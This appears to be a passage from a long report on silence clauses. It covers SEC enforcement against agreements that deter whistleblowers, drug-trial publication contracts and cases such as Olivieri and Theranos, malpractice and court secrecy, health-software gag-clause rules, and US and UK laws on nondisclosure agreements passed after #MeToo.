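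Some companies acted before the SEC approached them. Foot Locker began removing its award waivers in March 2024, but it used several templates and overlooked some of them until June. Acadia had also revised some of its templates. Neither order gives a reason for the changes, though earlier cases against other companies are a plausible one.

In March 2017, after the SEC had brought ten cases in about seven months, D. E. Shaw emailed all its employees that no agreement prevented them from going to regulators, according to the SEC's order against the firm. It put similar language into its handbook and required staff to acknowledge the relevant policies every year. But it left the employment agreement unchanged until 2019 and the release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. Employees' contracts therefore appeared to forbid what the firm's policy allowed. Someone leaving the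 firm in 2022 with millions of dollars at stake would probably have paid more attention to the contract than to the policy.

According to the SEC, Brink's also knew about the rule, because several law firms had sent it alerts, but it still used a restrictive agreement. Enforcement against one company can lead others to revise their contracts, but those revisions may be late or incomplete. The cases don't show how often that happens, because companies that fixed everything promptly would not appear in them.

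### Reports that never arrived

The SEC does not have to show that a clause deterred anyone, and it usually does not try to. In the KBR case, it found no apparent instance of the company preventing a report. In the Acadia, TransUnion and Foot Locker orders, it said it knew of nobody who had declined to speak with its staff.

That is weak evidence that the clauses were harmless, because an employee who obeyed one would have no reason to tell the SEC about it, and the SEC would rarely learn that a clause had stopped someone from reporting. It is equally weak evidence that the clauses worked, because many of the people who signed probably never knew of a violation to report.

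Among these cases, only the D. E. Shaw order describes a specific instance of someone being discouraged from reporting. The SEC was aware of one former employee whom the employment agreement and release had "initially discouraged" from communicating with its staff. The word "initially" suggests that the person later came forward, which is probably how the SEC found out. So the clause delayed at least one report. Nobody knows whether it permanently stopped others, since they would not have come forward.

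The number of tips the SEC receives also does not show whether its cases against silence clauses have led more people to report. It received more than 18,000 tips in the 2023 fiscal year, up by nearly half from 12,300 the year before, according to Legal Dive. But the fiscal year ended on 30 September, one day after the D. E. Shaw order and less than two weeks after CBRE's, so those cases can explain little of the rise. The SEC also paid a record of nearly $600 million in awards that year, and publicity about large awards may attract tips from people who never signed anything. Some tips are duplicates or prove to be of no use, so the total is also a poor measure of useful warnings.

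A better test would compare reports from people freed from a clause with reports from similar people still bound by one. The rule has applied nationwide since 2011, so there is no obvious comparison group. A company's letter to former employees might provide one if researchers could see when each person received it and whether they then contacted the SEC, but the programme's confidentiality makes that difficult for anyone outside the agency. Research on whether awards bring in more tips faces a related problem, discussed in a later section.

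### Whether the penalties are large enough

Calitri, a lawyer at the whistleblower firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, argues that companies keep using illegal clauses because the penalties are too low. Brink's paid $400,000 over agreements with at least 10,000 employees, or at most $40 per employee. It had threatened each of them with a $75,000 bill. The table compares penalties per signer or agreement for cases where a count is available.

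| Company | Signers or agreements | Penalty | Penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brink's (2022) | At least 10,000 | $400,000 | At most $40 |
| Monolith (2023) | 22 | $225,000 | About $10,200 |
| CBRE (2023) | More than 800 | $375,000 | Under $470 |
| D. E. Shaw (2023) | About 400 releases | $10 million | About $25,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) | At least 362 | $18 million | At most $49,700 |
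| Acadia (2024) | 154 | $1,386,000 | $9,000 |
| TransUnion (2024) | 32 | $312,000 | $9,750 |
| LSB Industries (2024) | 16 | $156,000 | $9,750 |
| Foot Locker (2026) | About 148 | $148,000 | About $1,000 |

The figure for D. E. Shaw is too high because it leaves out the employment agreements that the order also covers. The count for LSB, a chemical company in the September 2024 group, comes from BCLP's *SEC again cracks down on companies that restrict whistleblowers* (2024).

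The SEC appears to have used a rate per agreement in that group, since the penalties for AppFolio, Smart for Life and a.k.a. Brands are also exact multiples of $9,750. Foot Locker's rate was roughly a tenth of that. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight describes the Foot Locker case as the first of its kind under Chair Paul Atkins and as a sign of continuity with the previous leadership (*SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections*, 2026). As Pillsbury points out, the SEC did bring the case without apparent fraud or harm to investors, but a single case at such a low rate is weak evidence that the policy has continued unchanged.

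A rough calculation with invented odds shows why the size of the penalty per agreement matters. Suppose a clause has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a report that would cost the company $20 million. The clause is then worth $2,000 to the company. A penalty of $1,000 per agreement would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if the SEC were certain to catch it. A penalty of $9,750 would not deter it either if the chance of getting caught were below about one in five.

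Calitri would treat every contract as a separate violation and apply at least the second of three statutory tiers, which in 2023 allowed up to $558,071 per violation for a company. For Brink's that would come to more than $5.5 billion, which depends much more on the size of the workforce than on the harm done. Even at the lowest tier, with up to $111,614 per violation, Foot Locker's maximum would be about $16.5 million, which leaves plenty of room for a penalty above $148,000.

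The argument also assumes that companies make a calculated decision to include these clauses. Some may, but Foot Locker's forgotten templates and the mismatch between D. E. Shaw's policy and its contracts look more like neglect. If neglect is the main cause, modest penalties and publicity may be enough to make companies check their forms, and very large penalties would add little. Reducing penalties for companies that start fixing the problem themselves, as Foot Locker did, also gives others a reason to do so.

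The SEC found that D. E. Shaw acted "willfully", which the order defines as meaning only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew that it was breaking a rule. The order doesn't support Calitri's reading that the finding shows deliberate or reckless disregard of the rule.

Small penalties also give people little financial reason to report illegal clauses to the SEC, though this problem is easier to fix. The SEC pays awards only when the penalty exceeds $1 million, so someone who reports only an illegal clause usually earns nothing. A report that led to the D. E. Shaw penalty could have qualified for an award of $1 million to $3 million, while the same report about Foot Locker would not have qualified.

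### Disputes about the SEC's authority

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, has criticised the agency for reading the rule too broadly. She agreed that Brink's broke it, but in the settlement Brink's also promised to state in all its US employment agreements that employees could communicate with any federal, state or local agency and keep any award. In *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, Peirce (2022) argued that Congress gave the SEC power to protect the flow of information to the SEC, and that the agency should not use settlements to obtain promises it could not impose.

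Peirce's legal point seems right, and the order treated the promise as voluntary. The practical case for the broader wording is also strong. An employee who reads that the contract permits reports to the SEC may conclude that it forbids reports to everyone else. Many hazards are another agency's responsibility, and an employee may not know which. But if Peirce is right, lawmakers who want to protect warnings to a health regulator or an AI safety body will have to do so by statute.

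Commissioner Peirce dissented altogether in the case of David Hansen, a co-founder of the software company NS8. An employee had sent the SEC a tip that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers, then raised this with Hansen and threatened to tell customers and investors. Hansen and the chief executive took steps that the SEC said cut the employee's access to company systems, and the chief executive later fired the employee. In *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen* (2022), Peirce argued that Hansen had not prevented the employee from talking to the SEC. In her view, losing access to data might affect what a whistleblower could tell the agency, but not whether they could speak to it. She also warned that a broad reading of the rule could penalise ordinary security measures.

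A tip without documents is easier to ignore, so a company can weaken a report by removing someone's access to data after they raise a concern. But companies have good reason to restrict access to sensitive data when somebody threatens to publish it, and the SEC did not state in its order that Hansen knew about the tip. The company's motive probably matters most, but it is harder to prove that a company restricted access because of a report to the agency, and not because of a real risk to the data, than to prove the wording of a contract.

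Defendants have also challenged the rule itself. In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*, the company had settled with two investors who accused its chief executive of misleading them. According to JD Supra, the settlement prohibited communications with regulators, and the SEC alleged that the company and chief executive tried to enforce it. The defendants argued that Congress had authorised protection only for employees who blow the whistle, while the rule protects anyone, and that the rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

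Judge Victor Marrero of the federal trial court in Manhattan rejected both objections in July 2021. On the first, he relied on the statute's definition of a whistleblower as "any individual". The ruling supports the SEC's later cases over contracts with customers, such as its case against J.P. Morgan. But it does not bind other courts, and because most companies settle, few judges have had to consider the question.

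### Trafigura and the SEC's own silence rule

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has a similar rule for its own whistleblower programme. The first company it enforced the rule against was Trafigura, a commodity trader, in June 2024. Trafigura's employment and separation agreements had broad confidentiality terms with no exception for reports to regulators. The company paid $55 million, but the settlement also covered the misuse of confidential information and the manipulation of a fuel oil price benchmark. As with Activision, it is unclear how much of the total was for the clause. The case does show that a second financial regulator considers the lack of such an exception a problem in itself.

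While the SEC was penalising companies for silence clauses, it also used one in its own settlements. Under Rule 202.5(e), a policy dating from 1972, it would settle only with defendants who agreed not to publicly deny its allegations. The SEC reasoned that a denial after a sanction might give the impression that the misconduct had never happened. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which sued over the policy, called it a "Gag Rule" that forbade even truthful criticism for life, as reported in National Law Review's *In Hawaii, Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in NCLA Case*.

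The group had asked the SEC in 2018 to let people settle without giving up the right to deny the charges. The SEC refused in January 2024, with one commissioner dissenting, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Amicus Brief Supports Constitutional Challenge To SEC “Gag Rule”*. In the same month, the SEC penalised J.P. Morgan for silencing customers who settled. In both cases the stronger party made silence a condition of settling, but the restrictions differed. J.P. Morgan's clients could not volunteer information to a regulator, while defendants who settled with the SEC could not publicly deny its charges.

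Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC rescinded the policy that month. The Foot Locker order, also from May, reflects the change: the company settled "without admitting" the findings, whereas earlier companies had settled "without admitting or denying" them. The repeal also affects how much weight the SEC's account of a case deserves, because almost all these orders are settlements whose facts no court has tested, and until 2026 the companies could not publicly dispute them. Companies that settle now can, so outsiders may learn where an employer thinks the SEC was wrong about its contracts.

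## Evidence from medicine: trial contracts, settlements and software licences

Researchers have studied large numbers of medical contracts, including hundreds of trial protocols and more than a hundred malpractice settlements. In several medical disputes, the hidden information later came out, so outsiders can compare what a company tried to keep quiet with what patients needed to know, which is rarely possible in the SEC's cases.

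### Who controls the results of a drug trial

Companies provide about 70% of the funding for clinical drug trials in the United States, but they usually rely on academic doctors to recruit and treat the patients. A contract determines who owns the data and who may publish. If the doctors see signs that a drug is dangerous, these terms affect whether they can tell other doctors.

A trial's protocol, or study plan, often states the publication terms, and ethics committees keep copies. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials*, read 44 protocols from 1994 and 1995 in Danish committee files. In 22 of them the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 contained other constraints. For example, a company could delay a paper by demanding new analyses or by saying it could not afford them.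 None of the published trial reports mentioned that the company owned the data or had to approve the paper. The researchers found similar terms in 44 protocols from 2004.

Gornall (2009) says in *Industry attack on academics* that the researchers chose Denmark because they could not get access to protocols in the UK. After they published, a national drug industry body accused them of scientific misconduct.

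Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied a much larger sample, 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the trial protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to "disapprove or at least review" what the academics wrote. This figure combines vetoes with mere rights of review. The researchers had planned to count them separately, but the wording was so often ambiguous that they merged them. The distinction matters because a right to block a paper threatens patients much more than a right to read a draft and send comments.

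Journal readers could seldom tell which terms applied to a trial. Kasenda and colleagues could see the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles reporting those trials did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions.

The more recent *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of how many companies had real control. It draws on documents for 42 trials approved in Denmark in late 2012 and early 2013, obtained through freedom of information requests. The company could delay publication in 21 trials, and in 13 the academics had to comply with its comments. Some restriction applied to 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but to only one of the ten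 to which a company merely contributed. None of the consent forms told patients about the restrictions, even though many people join trials to help others. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the files, so they cannot share their detailed data. Contracts may also have changed since these trials were approved.

American universities gave a more reassuring picture of their own standards. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed the administrators who negotiate trial contracts at 122 institutions, and 107 took part. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005), more than 85% said their office would reject a clause that let the company revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish. They agreed much less about subtler kinds of control:

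| Clause | Would allow | Would not allow | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company may insert its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Company may draft the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Investigators may not share data with third parties after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

The survey and the protocol studies do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different countries and administrators may describe their standards more strictly than they apply them. A university can also protect researchers' right to publish without ensuring that they have access to all the trial's data. In an earlier survey, described by Duke Health, the median institution reported that only 1% of its agreements required authors of multicentre reports to have independent access to all the data. Without the pooled data, researchers could miss a rare side effect that appeared once at each of ten hospitals,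 because each case might look like chance.

Disputes over these terms can be expensive. In September 2000, the company Immune Response brought a $7 million action against the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). UCSF researchers had published negative results for the company's experimental AIDS vaccine and had refused to let the company insert its own statistical analyses. The dispute ended after the university counterclaimed that the contract permitted publication.

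### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

An earlier dispute at UCSF was worse. In the late 1980s Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, hired Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist there, to compare it with three cheaper versions. The contract made the data confidential and required the company's written consent for publication. By the end of 1990 Dong had found that the four products were equivalent. Boots, which had since bought Flint, attacked the study's methods and complained to the university, whose reviewers found only minor problems.

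The medical journal *JAMA* accepted the paper in late 1994 and scheduled it for January 1995. Boots invoked the consent clause. The university's lawyers told Dong and her co-authors that they would have to defend themselves if the company sued, and she withdrew the paper less than two weeks before it was due to appear. Scientists at Boots then published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion. The study appeared only in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story and Boots's successor, Knoll, had stopped opposing publication. Drummond Rennie, a *JAMA* editor, described the dispute in an editorial, *Thyroid Storm*.

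The contract mattered, since without the consent clause Boots would have had little to sue over. But the company's campaign against the study had delayed it for years before it relied on the clause, and the paper was ready to print until the university declined to support the researchers. The clause mostly hid a waste of money. Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save $356 million a year, but their results did not suggest that Synthroid was harming anyone.

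### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri's dispute did concern danger to patients. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing the drug deferiprone in people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. These patients need regular transfusions, which load the body with iron, and deferiprone was meant to remove it. The drug company Apotex began supporting the research in 1993. Its contract for the main randomised trial let the company control the release of results until a year after the trial ended.

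In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, which would leave them exposed to iron damage. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the participants. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, and in May it stopped the trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else. She told the patients anyway. In early 1997 she saw signs that the drug might also be worsening liver scarring, and Apotex renewed its warnings. Her findings appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998.

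By then the trial contract's one-year restriction had run out, so the clause alone cannot explain why the conflict lasted so long. The University of Toronto was discussing a very large donation from Apotex at the time. In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as head of its programme for these patients, then reinstated her later that month after leading foreign specialists intervened. An independent inquiry by Thompson, Baird and Downie, published in 2001 for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, concluded that she had been right to warn her patients and that the hospital and university had failed to support her properly.

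The scientific question was harder than the ethical one. Regulators approved deferiprone in Europe in 1999 and in the US in 2011, both times for patients whom other treatment did not serve well. The patients still had a right to hear about a suspected risk while they were taking the drug, and a clause that delays warnings until the science is settled would defeat their purpose.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two employees who had signed confidentiality agreements, saw its machines give unreliable results. In March 2014 Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about how the company handled its quality checks. He also raised his concerns with the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, and resigned that April after her deputy sent a scathing reply. Cheung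 left the same month.

Shultz and Cheung both later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2015 Theranos's lawyers confronted Shultz at the home of his grandfather, a Theranos director, and pressed him to sign statements about his contacts with the press. He refused. Theranos never sued him, but his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit at a temporary address that she had given to almost nobody, so she suspected that someone was following her.

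Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, about seventeen months after she left Theranos, and the *Journal* published its first exposé the next month. The regulator's inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, but not of defrauding patients.

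The agreements gave the lawyers a legal basis for their threats, which frightened people mainly because of what a defence would cost. Surveillance added to the fear, as did family loyalty in Shultz's case. Nobody can tell how much sooner Cheung would have written to the regulator without an agreement. A signed agreement did not stop Shultz from making his first report, but he hid his name when he did. The federal trade secret immunity for reports to officials did not exist until May 2016. It would have helped Cheung when she wrote to the regulator, but it would not have helped either of them when they spoke to the reporter.

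### Malpractice settlements

When a patient settles a claim against a doctor, the hospital knows what went wrong, but future patients usually do not. Sage and colleagues (2015) studied settlements at the University of Texas System, which insures its own 6,000 physicians. The system closed 715 claims during the three periods they examined between 2001 and 2012, according to MDedge. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice nondisclosure terms can vary* reports that 124 settlements met the study's criteria, with an average payment of $185,000, and that 110 of them (89%) contained nondisclosure terms.

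All 110 agreements kept the terms and the amount secret, but disclosing these would tell other patients little about safety. Sage and colleagues also found that 51 forbade the patient to disclose the facts of the claim, 29 forbade reports to regulators, and only three barred disparagement. The university has since stopped forbidding reports to regulators, according to *Use of nondisclosure agreements in medical malpractice settlements*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

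The terms became stricter after Texas capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 2003. Sage and colleagues found a ban on reports to regulators in 44% of agreements from 2009 to 2012, up from 12% in the earlier periods. Patients with weaker claims may have had less power to refuse. The theory of hush money treats silence as something a victim sells, and hospitals seem to have got more of it from patients with less bargaining power. The change could also reflect a new template, since the agreements came from one institution and varied without much apparent logic.

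Michelle Mello, who led the survey of trial contracts, co-wrote a commentary on the study. The commentary describes bans on disclosing the facts, even when the doctor and hospital are not named, as "hard to justify", according to Stanford Law School's *SLS Professor Questions Secrecy of Some Medical Malpractice Settlements*. It would leave some other terms open to negotiation.

### Secrecy by order of a court

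Lawsuits over dangerous drugs and devices produce some of the best evidence about them, because companies must hand over internal documents. Much of this evidence stays secret under protective orders, in which a judge limits what the parties, their lawyers and their experts may do with evidence they obtain from each other. Federal judges may issue one for "good cause", and often sign wording that both sides have already agreed on. Agreeing lets the company avoid publicity and gets the plaintiffs' lawyers the documents sooner.

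Someone who breaks such an order risks punishment for contempt, whereas someone who breaks a contract risks a claim for money. But the judge can lift the order at any time, and a newspaper that signed nothing can ask for that. The order also covers less than a contract can. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a protective order that left the newspaper free to publish the same information if it obtained it outside the lawsuit. An injured patient under a typical order can therefore still describe the injury, which a settlement contract can forbid.

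For its 2019 series *Hidden Injustice*, Reuters examined the 115 largest groups of product liability suits that federal courts had combined over about twenty years. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of them. The groups with sealed evidence included nearly 250,000 individual suits over drugs, medical devices, cars and other products. Judges gave no explanation in 85% of the cases where Reuters found such sealing. The legal requirement of good cause for sealing therefore appears to have worked poorly, probably because neither side had a reason to object.

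Reuters gave most attention to OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001, alleging that it had misled doctors about the risk of addiction. A state judge let Purdue's internal documents be filed under seal, and found that the evidence was strong enough for a jury to hear. The state settled in 2004 for $10 million, and the documents stayed secret. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading marketing of the drug, but doctors continued to prescribe it on a large scale. It is therefore unclear how many lives earlier disclosure would have saved, although it would at least have let doctors compare Purdue's sales pitch with its own records.

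These documents would have stayed sealed even if the law had voided every silence clause in an employment contract. Reforming contracts alone would still allow documents to be sealed, just as Daughety and Reinganum warned that banning sealing would still allow secrecy through private contracts.

### The rule for health-record software

Hospitals use electronic health records to keep notes and order drugs. Poor design can hurt patients, for example when the program fills in a default dose that the doctor does not notice. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 software contracts from healthcare providers in three states, covering six large vendors. MedCity News reported that all but one contained a gag clause. Politico described doctors as unable to discuss specific failings in public.

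RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) cites attorneys who disputed that description. They had negotiated hundreds of these contracts and had never seen a true ban on disparagement. In their experience, doctors could complain freely but got into trouble if they broke the confidentiality and intellectual property terms. This restriction is narrower than Politico implied, but still serious for safety, because a complaint is hard to check without a picture of the faulty screen. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* quotes a medical informatics officer whose vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. The officer was also not allowed to share the document that set out the policy.

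There was still no official count of such terms when the government proposed to ban them in 2019, according to WBUR (2019).

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress had already made free communication a condition of federal certification for health software. Certification matters commercially because hospitals need certified products to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. The detailed rule, 45 CFR 170.403, took effect in 2020, but the federal office for health information technology (ONC) held off enforcing it until April 2021, according to its guide *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022).

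The rule protects communication about six subjects: usability, security, the exchange of data with other systems, users' experiences, the vendor's business practices in exchanging data, and the way people have used the product. The text in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* then forbids any restriction at all, even on confidential or proprietary information, when someone communicates about those subjects for one of these purposes:

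- to make a disclosure that the law requires
- to tell government agencies, healthcare accreditation bodies or patient safety organisations about adverse events, hazards and other unsafe conditions
- to tell government agencies about cybersecurity threats and incidents
- to tell government agencies about unlawful practices, including information blocking, which means obstructing the exchange of health data
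- to tell ONC or its certification bodies that a vendor has broken the certification rules

The second purpose is the most important for warnings of danger. It allows a person to report a hazard without suspecting that anyone broke the law, whereas the SEC's rule and the trade secret immunity require that suspicion. Some of the permitted recipients are private bodies with expertise in patient safety.

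For other communications, including those to the public, vendors may impose only limited restrictions. They may restrict what their own employees and contractors say, protect parts of the software that users do not see, and keep pre-market testing confidential until release. They may also protect intellectual property, but no more broadly than necessary and without preventing fair use. Users may publish screenshots, but vendors may forbid them to alter the images or share more than they need to make their point.

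Suppose that a prescribing screen fills in twice the intended dose. The rule would then work like this:

| Communication about the fault | May the vendor restrict it? |
|---|---|
| A nurse sends a government agency screenshots and confidential manuals | No |
| A nurse posts a screenshot on a blog | Only by limiting alterations and the number of images |
| A hospital programmer publishes the source code behind the fault | Yes |
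| The programmer sends the same code to a patient safety organisation | No |
| The vendor's own engineer reports the hazard to a government agency | No |
| The vendor's own engineer tells a journalist | Yes |

Vendors' own employees, who may find a fault before any hospital does, therefore have strong protection when they report it to agencies but none when they disclose it publicly. The rule also binds only vendors, so a hospital that bought the software could still use its own confidentiality policy to stop a nurse from blogging about a fault.

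Besides barring vendors from enforcing forbidden clauses, the rule requires them to remove those clauses from existing contracts at the next renewal or modification. Until then, they must write to the affected customers every year to say that they will not enforce them. According to ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020), a vendor that enforces a forbidden clause risks losing its certification, and the rule also covers retaliation and intimidation. But a vendor may still sue over intellectual property, and such a suit is not automatically retaliation, so a cautious hospital lawyer might well advise against publishing.

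The rule appears to remain in place after a recent round of deregulation. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the government finished a reform of the certification programme in October but scaled it back from an earlier proposal. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) lists changes to five certification conditions, but not to the one on communications.

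### Little sign of more screenshots

In *Electronic health record "gag clauses" and the prevalence of screenshots*, Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023) tested whether the rule changed what researchers publish. They searched for American journal articles about the usability and safety of health records and counted those with a screenshot of a problem. The share with one was 7.6% (6 of 79) from 2015 to 2019 and 7.5% (3 of 40) from 2020 to April 2023. The share that lacked a screenshot but would have benefited from one rose from 10% to 20%.

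This is weak evidence that the rule failed. With only three articles in the later group, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the study could easily have missed a doubling of the rate. Some of the later articles were probably written before the rule took effect. Bapna and colleagues also looked only at journals, while the rule most strongly protects reports to agencies and safety bodies.

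Their explanations are still plausible. Authors and publishers may not understand the rule, and hospitals might not want to annoy a vendor they depend on for repairs and upgrades. The American Medical Association has tried to address the first problem with Henry's *Myth or fact?*, which says that physicians often keep quiet because they fear a gag clause, and calls the idea that they cannot speak a myth. If many doctors still believe they cannot speak years after the change, the annual letters to customers may not be reaching the people who use the software.

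### Whether the clauses suppressed results

The famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies succeed in silencing people, because we know about them only because the silencing eventually failed. Dong and Olivieri published, and Shultz's parents could pay for lawyers. A researcher who gave in to a company's first letter would probably not appear in any newspaper or inquiry. The known cases may also exaggerate how hard companies usually have to fight, since a milder threat would have been enough to silence most people.

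The contract studies avoid this problem by starting from the contracts, but they do not show what happened afterwards. A company with a veto may never use it, and a company that reads a draft may have an innocent reason, such as checking for errors or filing a patent application before publication.

Kasenda and colleagues' study allows a crude test of whether publication restrictions keep trials out of journals. Of the 393 trials in which the company could review or block papers, 240 (61%) were published in a journal, compared with 28 of the 39 (72%) in which the protocol left the academics free to publish. If the restricted trials had been published at the higher rate, about 42 more would have appeared. But with only 39 trials in the second group, the gap could be due to chance, and most of those trials had academic sponsors, so they differed in other ways too. Across the whole sample, company-sponsored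 and investigator-sponsored trials were published at the same rate, 60%.

Publication is also a crude measure, because a company can allow a paper to be published after removing side effects from the text. A better test would compare the harms reported to regulators with those reported in the journal article, separately for trials in which the company had a veto, a right of review or neither. Researchers would need the contracts and the regulators' files for the same trials, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues' experience suggests they might have to promise confidentiality to get them.

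## The laws on nondisclosure agreements passed after #MeToo

In October 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Harvey Weinstein had settled with at least eight women over nearly three decades. These women generally could not warn others, and only Weinstein, his lawyers and a few colleagues could see the pattern. Many of the women who met Weinstein later could have avoided him if someone had warned them, unlike the later plaintiff in *Hush money*, who has already been hurt.

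The agreements could also cut the women off from help. Zelda Perkins later told British MPs that she was not allowed to keep a copy of hers, and that any therapist she talked to about the events would have had to sign an NDA first. The Weinstein Company's staff had signed separate NDAs when they were hired, so even people who had only seen or heard something were bound.

Congress responded first, through the tax code. Since December 2017, companies cannot deduct a sexual harassment settlement from their taxable income if it comes with an NDA. At the 21% corporate rate, the NDA adds $105,000 to the after-tax cost of a $500,000 settlement. A company will still want the NDA if secrecy is worth more to it than the lost deduction. Several states went further and voided the clauses.

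### How the laws differ

The table compares the main American laws with Britain's new rules and those of Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province.

| Law | Protected subject | Agreements covered | Can the victim choose secrecy? | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, settlements (2018, widened 2021) | Facts of a harassment or discrimination claim | Settlements after a lawsuit or agency complaint | Only to hide their identity | Clause void |
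| California, employment (2021) | Acts at work that the employee reasonably believes are unlawful | Employment and separation agreements | No, but many negotiated settlements are exempt | Clause void and unlawful to use |
| New Jersey (2019) | Details of a discrimination, retaliation or harassment claim | Employment contracts and settlements | They may stay quiet, but cannot bind themselves to | Clause unenforceable; legal fees if the employer tries to enforce it |
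| Illinois (2019, widened 2026) | Unlawful employment practices | Employment contracts and settlements | Yes, with safeguards | Clause void; legal fees and, since 2026, other losses |
| New York (2018, later widened) | Facts of a discrimination claim | Employment contracts and settlements | Yes, with safeguards | Clause void; some penalty terms also undo the settlement |
| Washington (2022) | Illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, wage violations and sexual assault, and conduct against a "clear mandate of public policy" | Employment contracts and settlements | No | Clause void; damages of at least $10,000 |
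| Speak Out Act, federal (2022) | Sexual harassment and assault | Only agreements signed before the dispute | Yes, in a settlement | Clause unenforceable |
| Britain (due January 2027) | Harassment, discrimination and the employer's response | New agreements between workers and employers | Yes, on conditions still to be settled | Clause void |
| Prince Edward Island (2022) | Harassment and discrimination | Mainly settlements | Yes, unless secrecy endangers others | Clause unenforceable; possible fine |

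California's SB 820, passed in 2018, stopped settlements from hiding the facts of sexual harassment and certain sex discrimination claims. Its workplace provisions covered only discrimination based on sex, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law therefore didn't cover everything Ifeoma Ozoma and her colleague Aerica Shimizu Banks disclosed in 2020, when they broke their NDAs to describe race and sex discrimination at their former employer, Pinterest. Ozoma then worked with the state senator Connie Leyva on a broader bill, SB 331, and later created the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for employees thinking of speaking out.

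SB 331, published as the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), extended the settlement rule to harassment and discrimination of every kind. Employers also may not forbid departing employees to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. If a contract restricts what employees may say about working conditions, it must state that they can still discuss harassment, discrimination "or any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". That statement helps people who have read the contract but know nothing about the statute. Employers must also give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer.

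California's law appears to allow a settlement to keep the facts secret if the employee complained to human resources and settled before filing anything elsewhere. The settlement rule applies only after someone has filed a lawsuit or a complaint with an agency. The rule on separation agreements exempts negotiated settlements of complaints, including those that an employee made only through the company's internal process. An employer who wants secrecy therefore has a reason to settle before the employee files.

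New Jersey's law covers any term with the "purpose or effect" of concealing the details of a claim. In *Savage v. Township of Neptune*, the state's courts had to decide whether the law covered a nondisparagement clause. Christine Savage, a former police sergeant, had sued the township over sexual harassment and discrimination. She settled in 2020 and promised not to disparage the parties' past behaviour. Weeks later she criticised the police department's treatment of women in a television interview, and the township asked a court to enforce the clause.

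The trial judge found that Savage had broken her promise and ordered her to pay legal fees. An appeals court reversed that finding only because it thought her remarks concerned the present and future, and it still considered the clause enforceable. In May 2024 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the township could not use the clause, whatever the agreement called it, to stop her from discussing the details of her claims. The ruling closed an obvious way around the statute, but Savage waited nearly four years for it.

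New York and Illinois allow confidentiality in a settlement if the person who complained prefers it. *Make Work Pay* (2026), the UK government's consultation paper on Britain's own reform, reports that New York gives complainants 21 days to consider the agreement and seven days after signing to withdraw. They can waive only the first period. Illinois uses the same periods. New York is more lenient about contracts signed at hiring, which may still restrict public statements about future discrimination if they state that employees can speak to a lawyer, the police and civil rights agencies.

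New York added its strongest sanction in 2023. If a settlement requires a complainant who speaks to pay a preset sum or return the settlement money, the complainant's promise not to sue is unenforceable. An employer could therefore pay a settlement and still be sued. McKayla Maroney's agreement contained a term of this kind, a $125,000 penalty for speaking.

Since January 2026, Illinois has protected speech about violations of employment law more generally, including workplace safety law. It also restricts employers' use of another state's law to avoid these rules. Arnow-Richman and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a company operating in several states could choose the most lenient state's law for its whole workforce.

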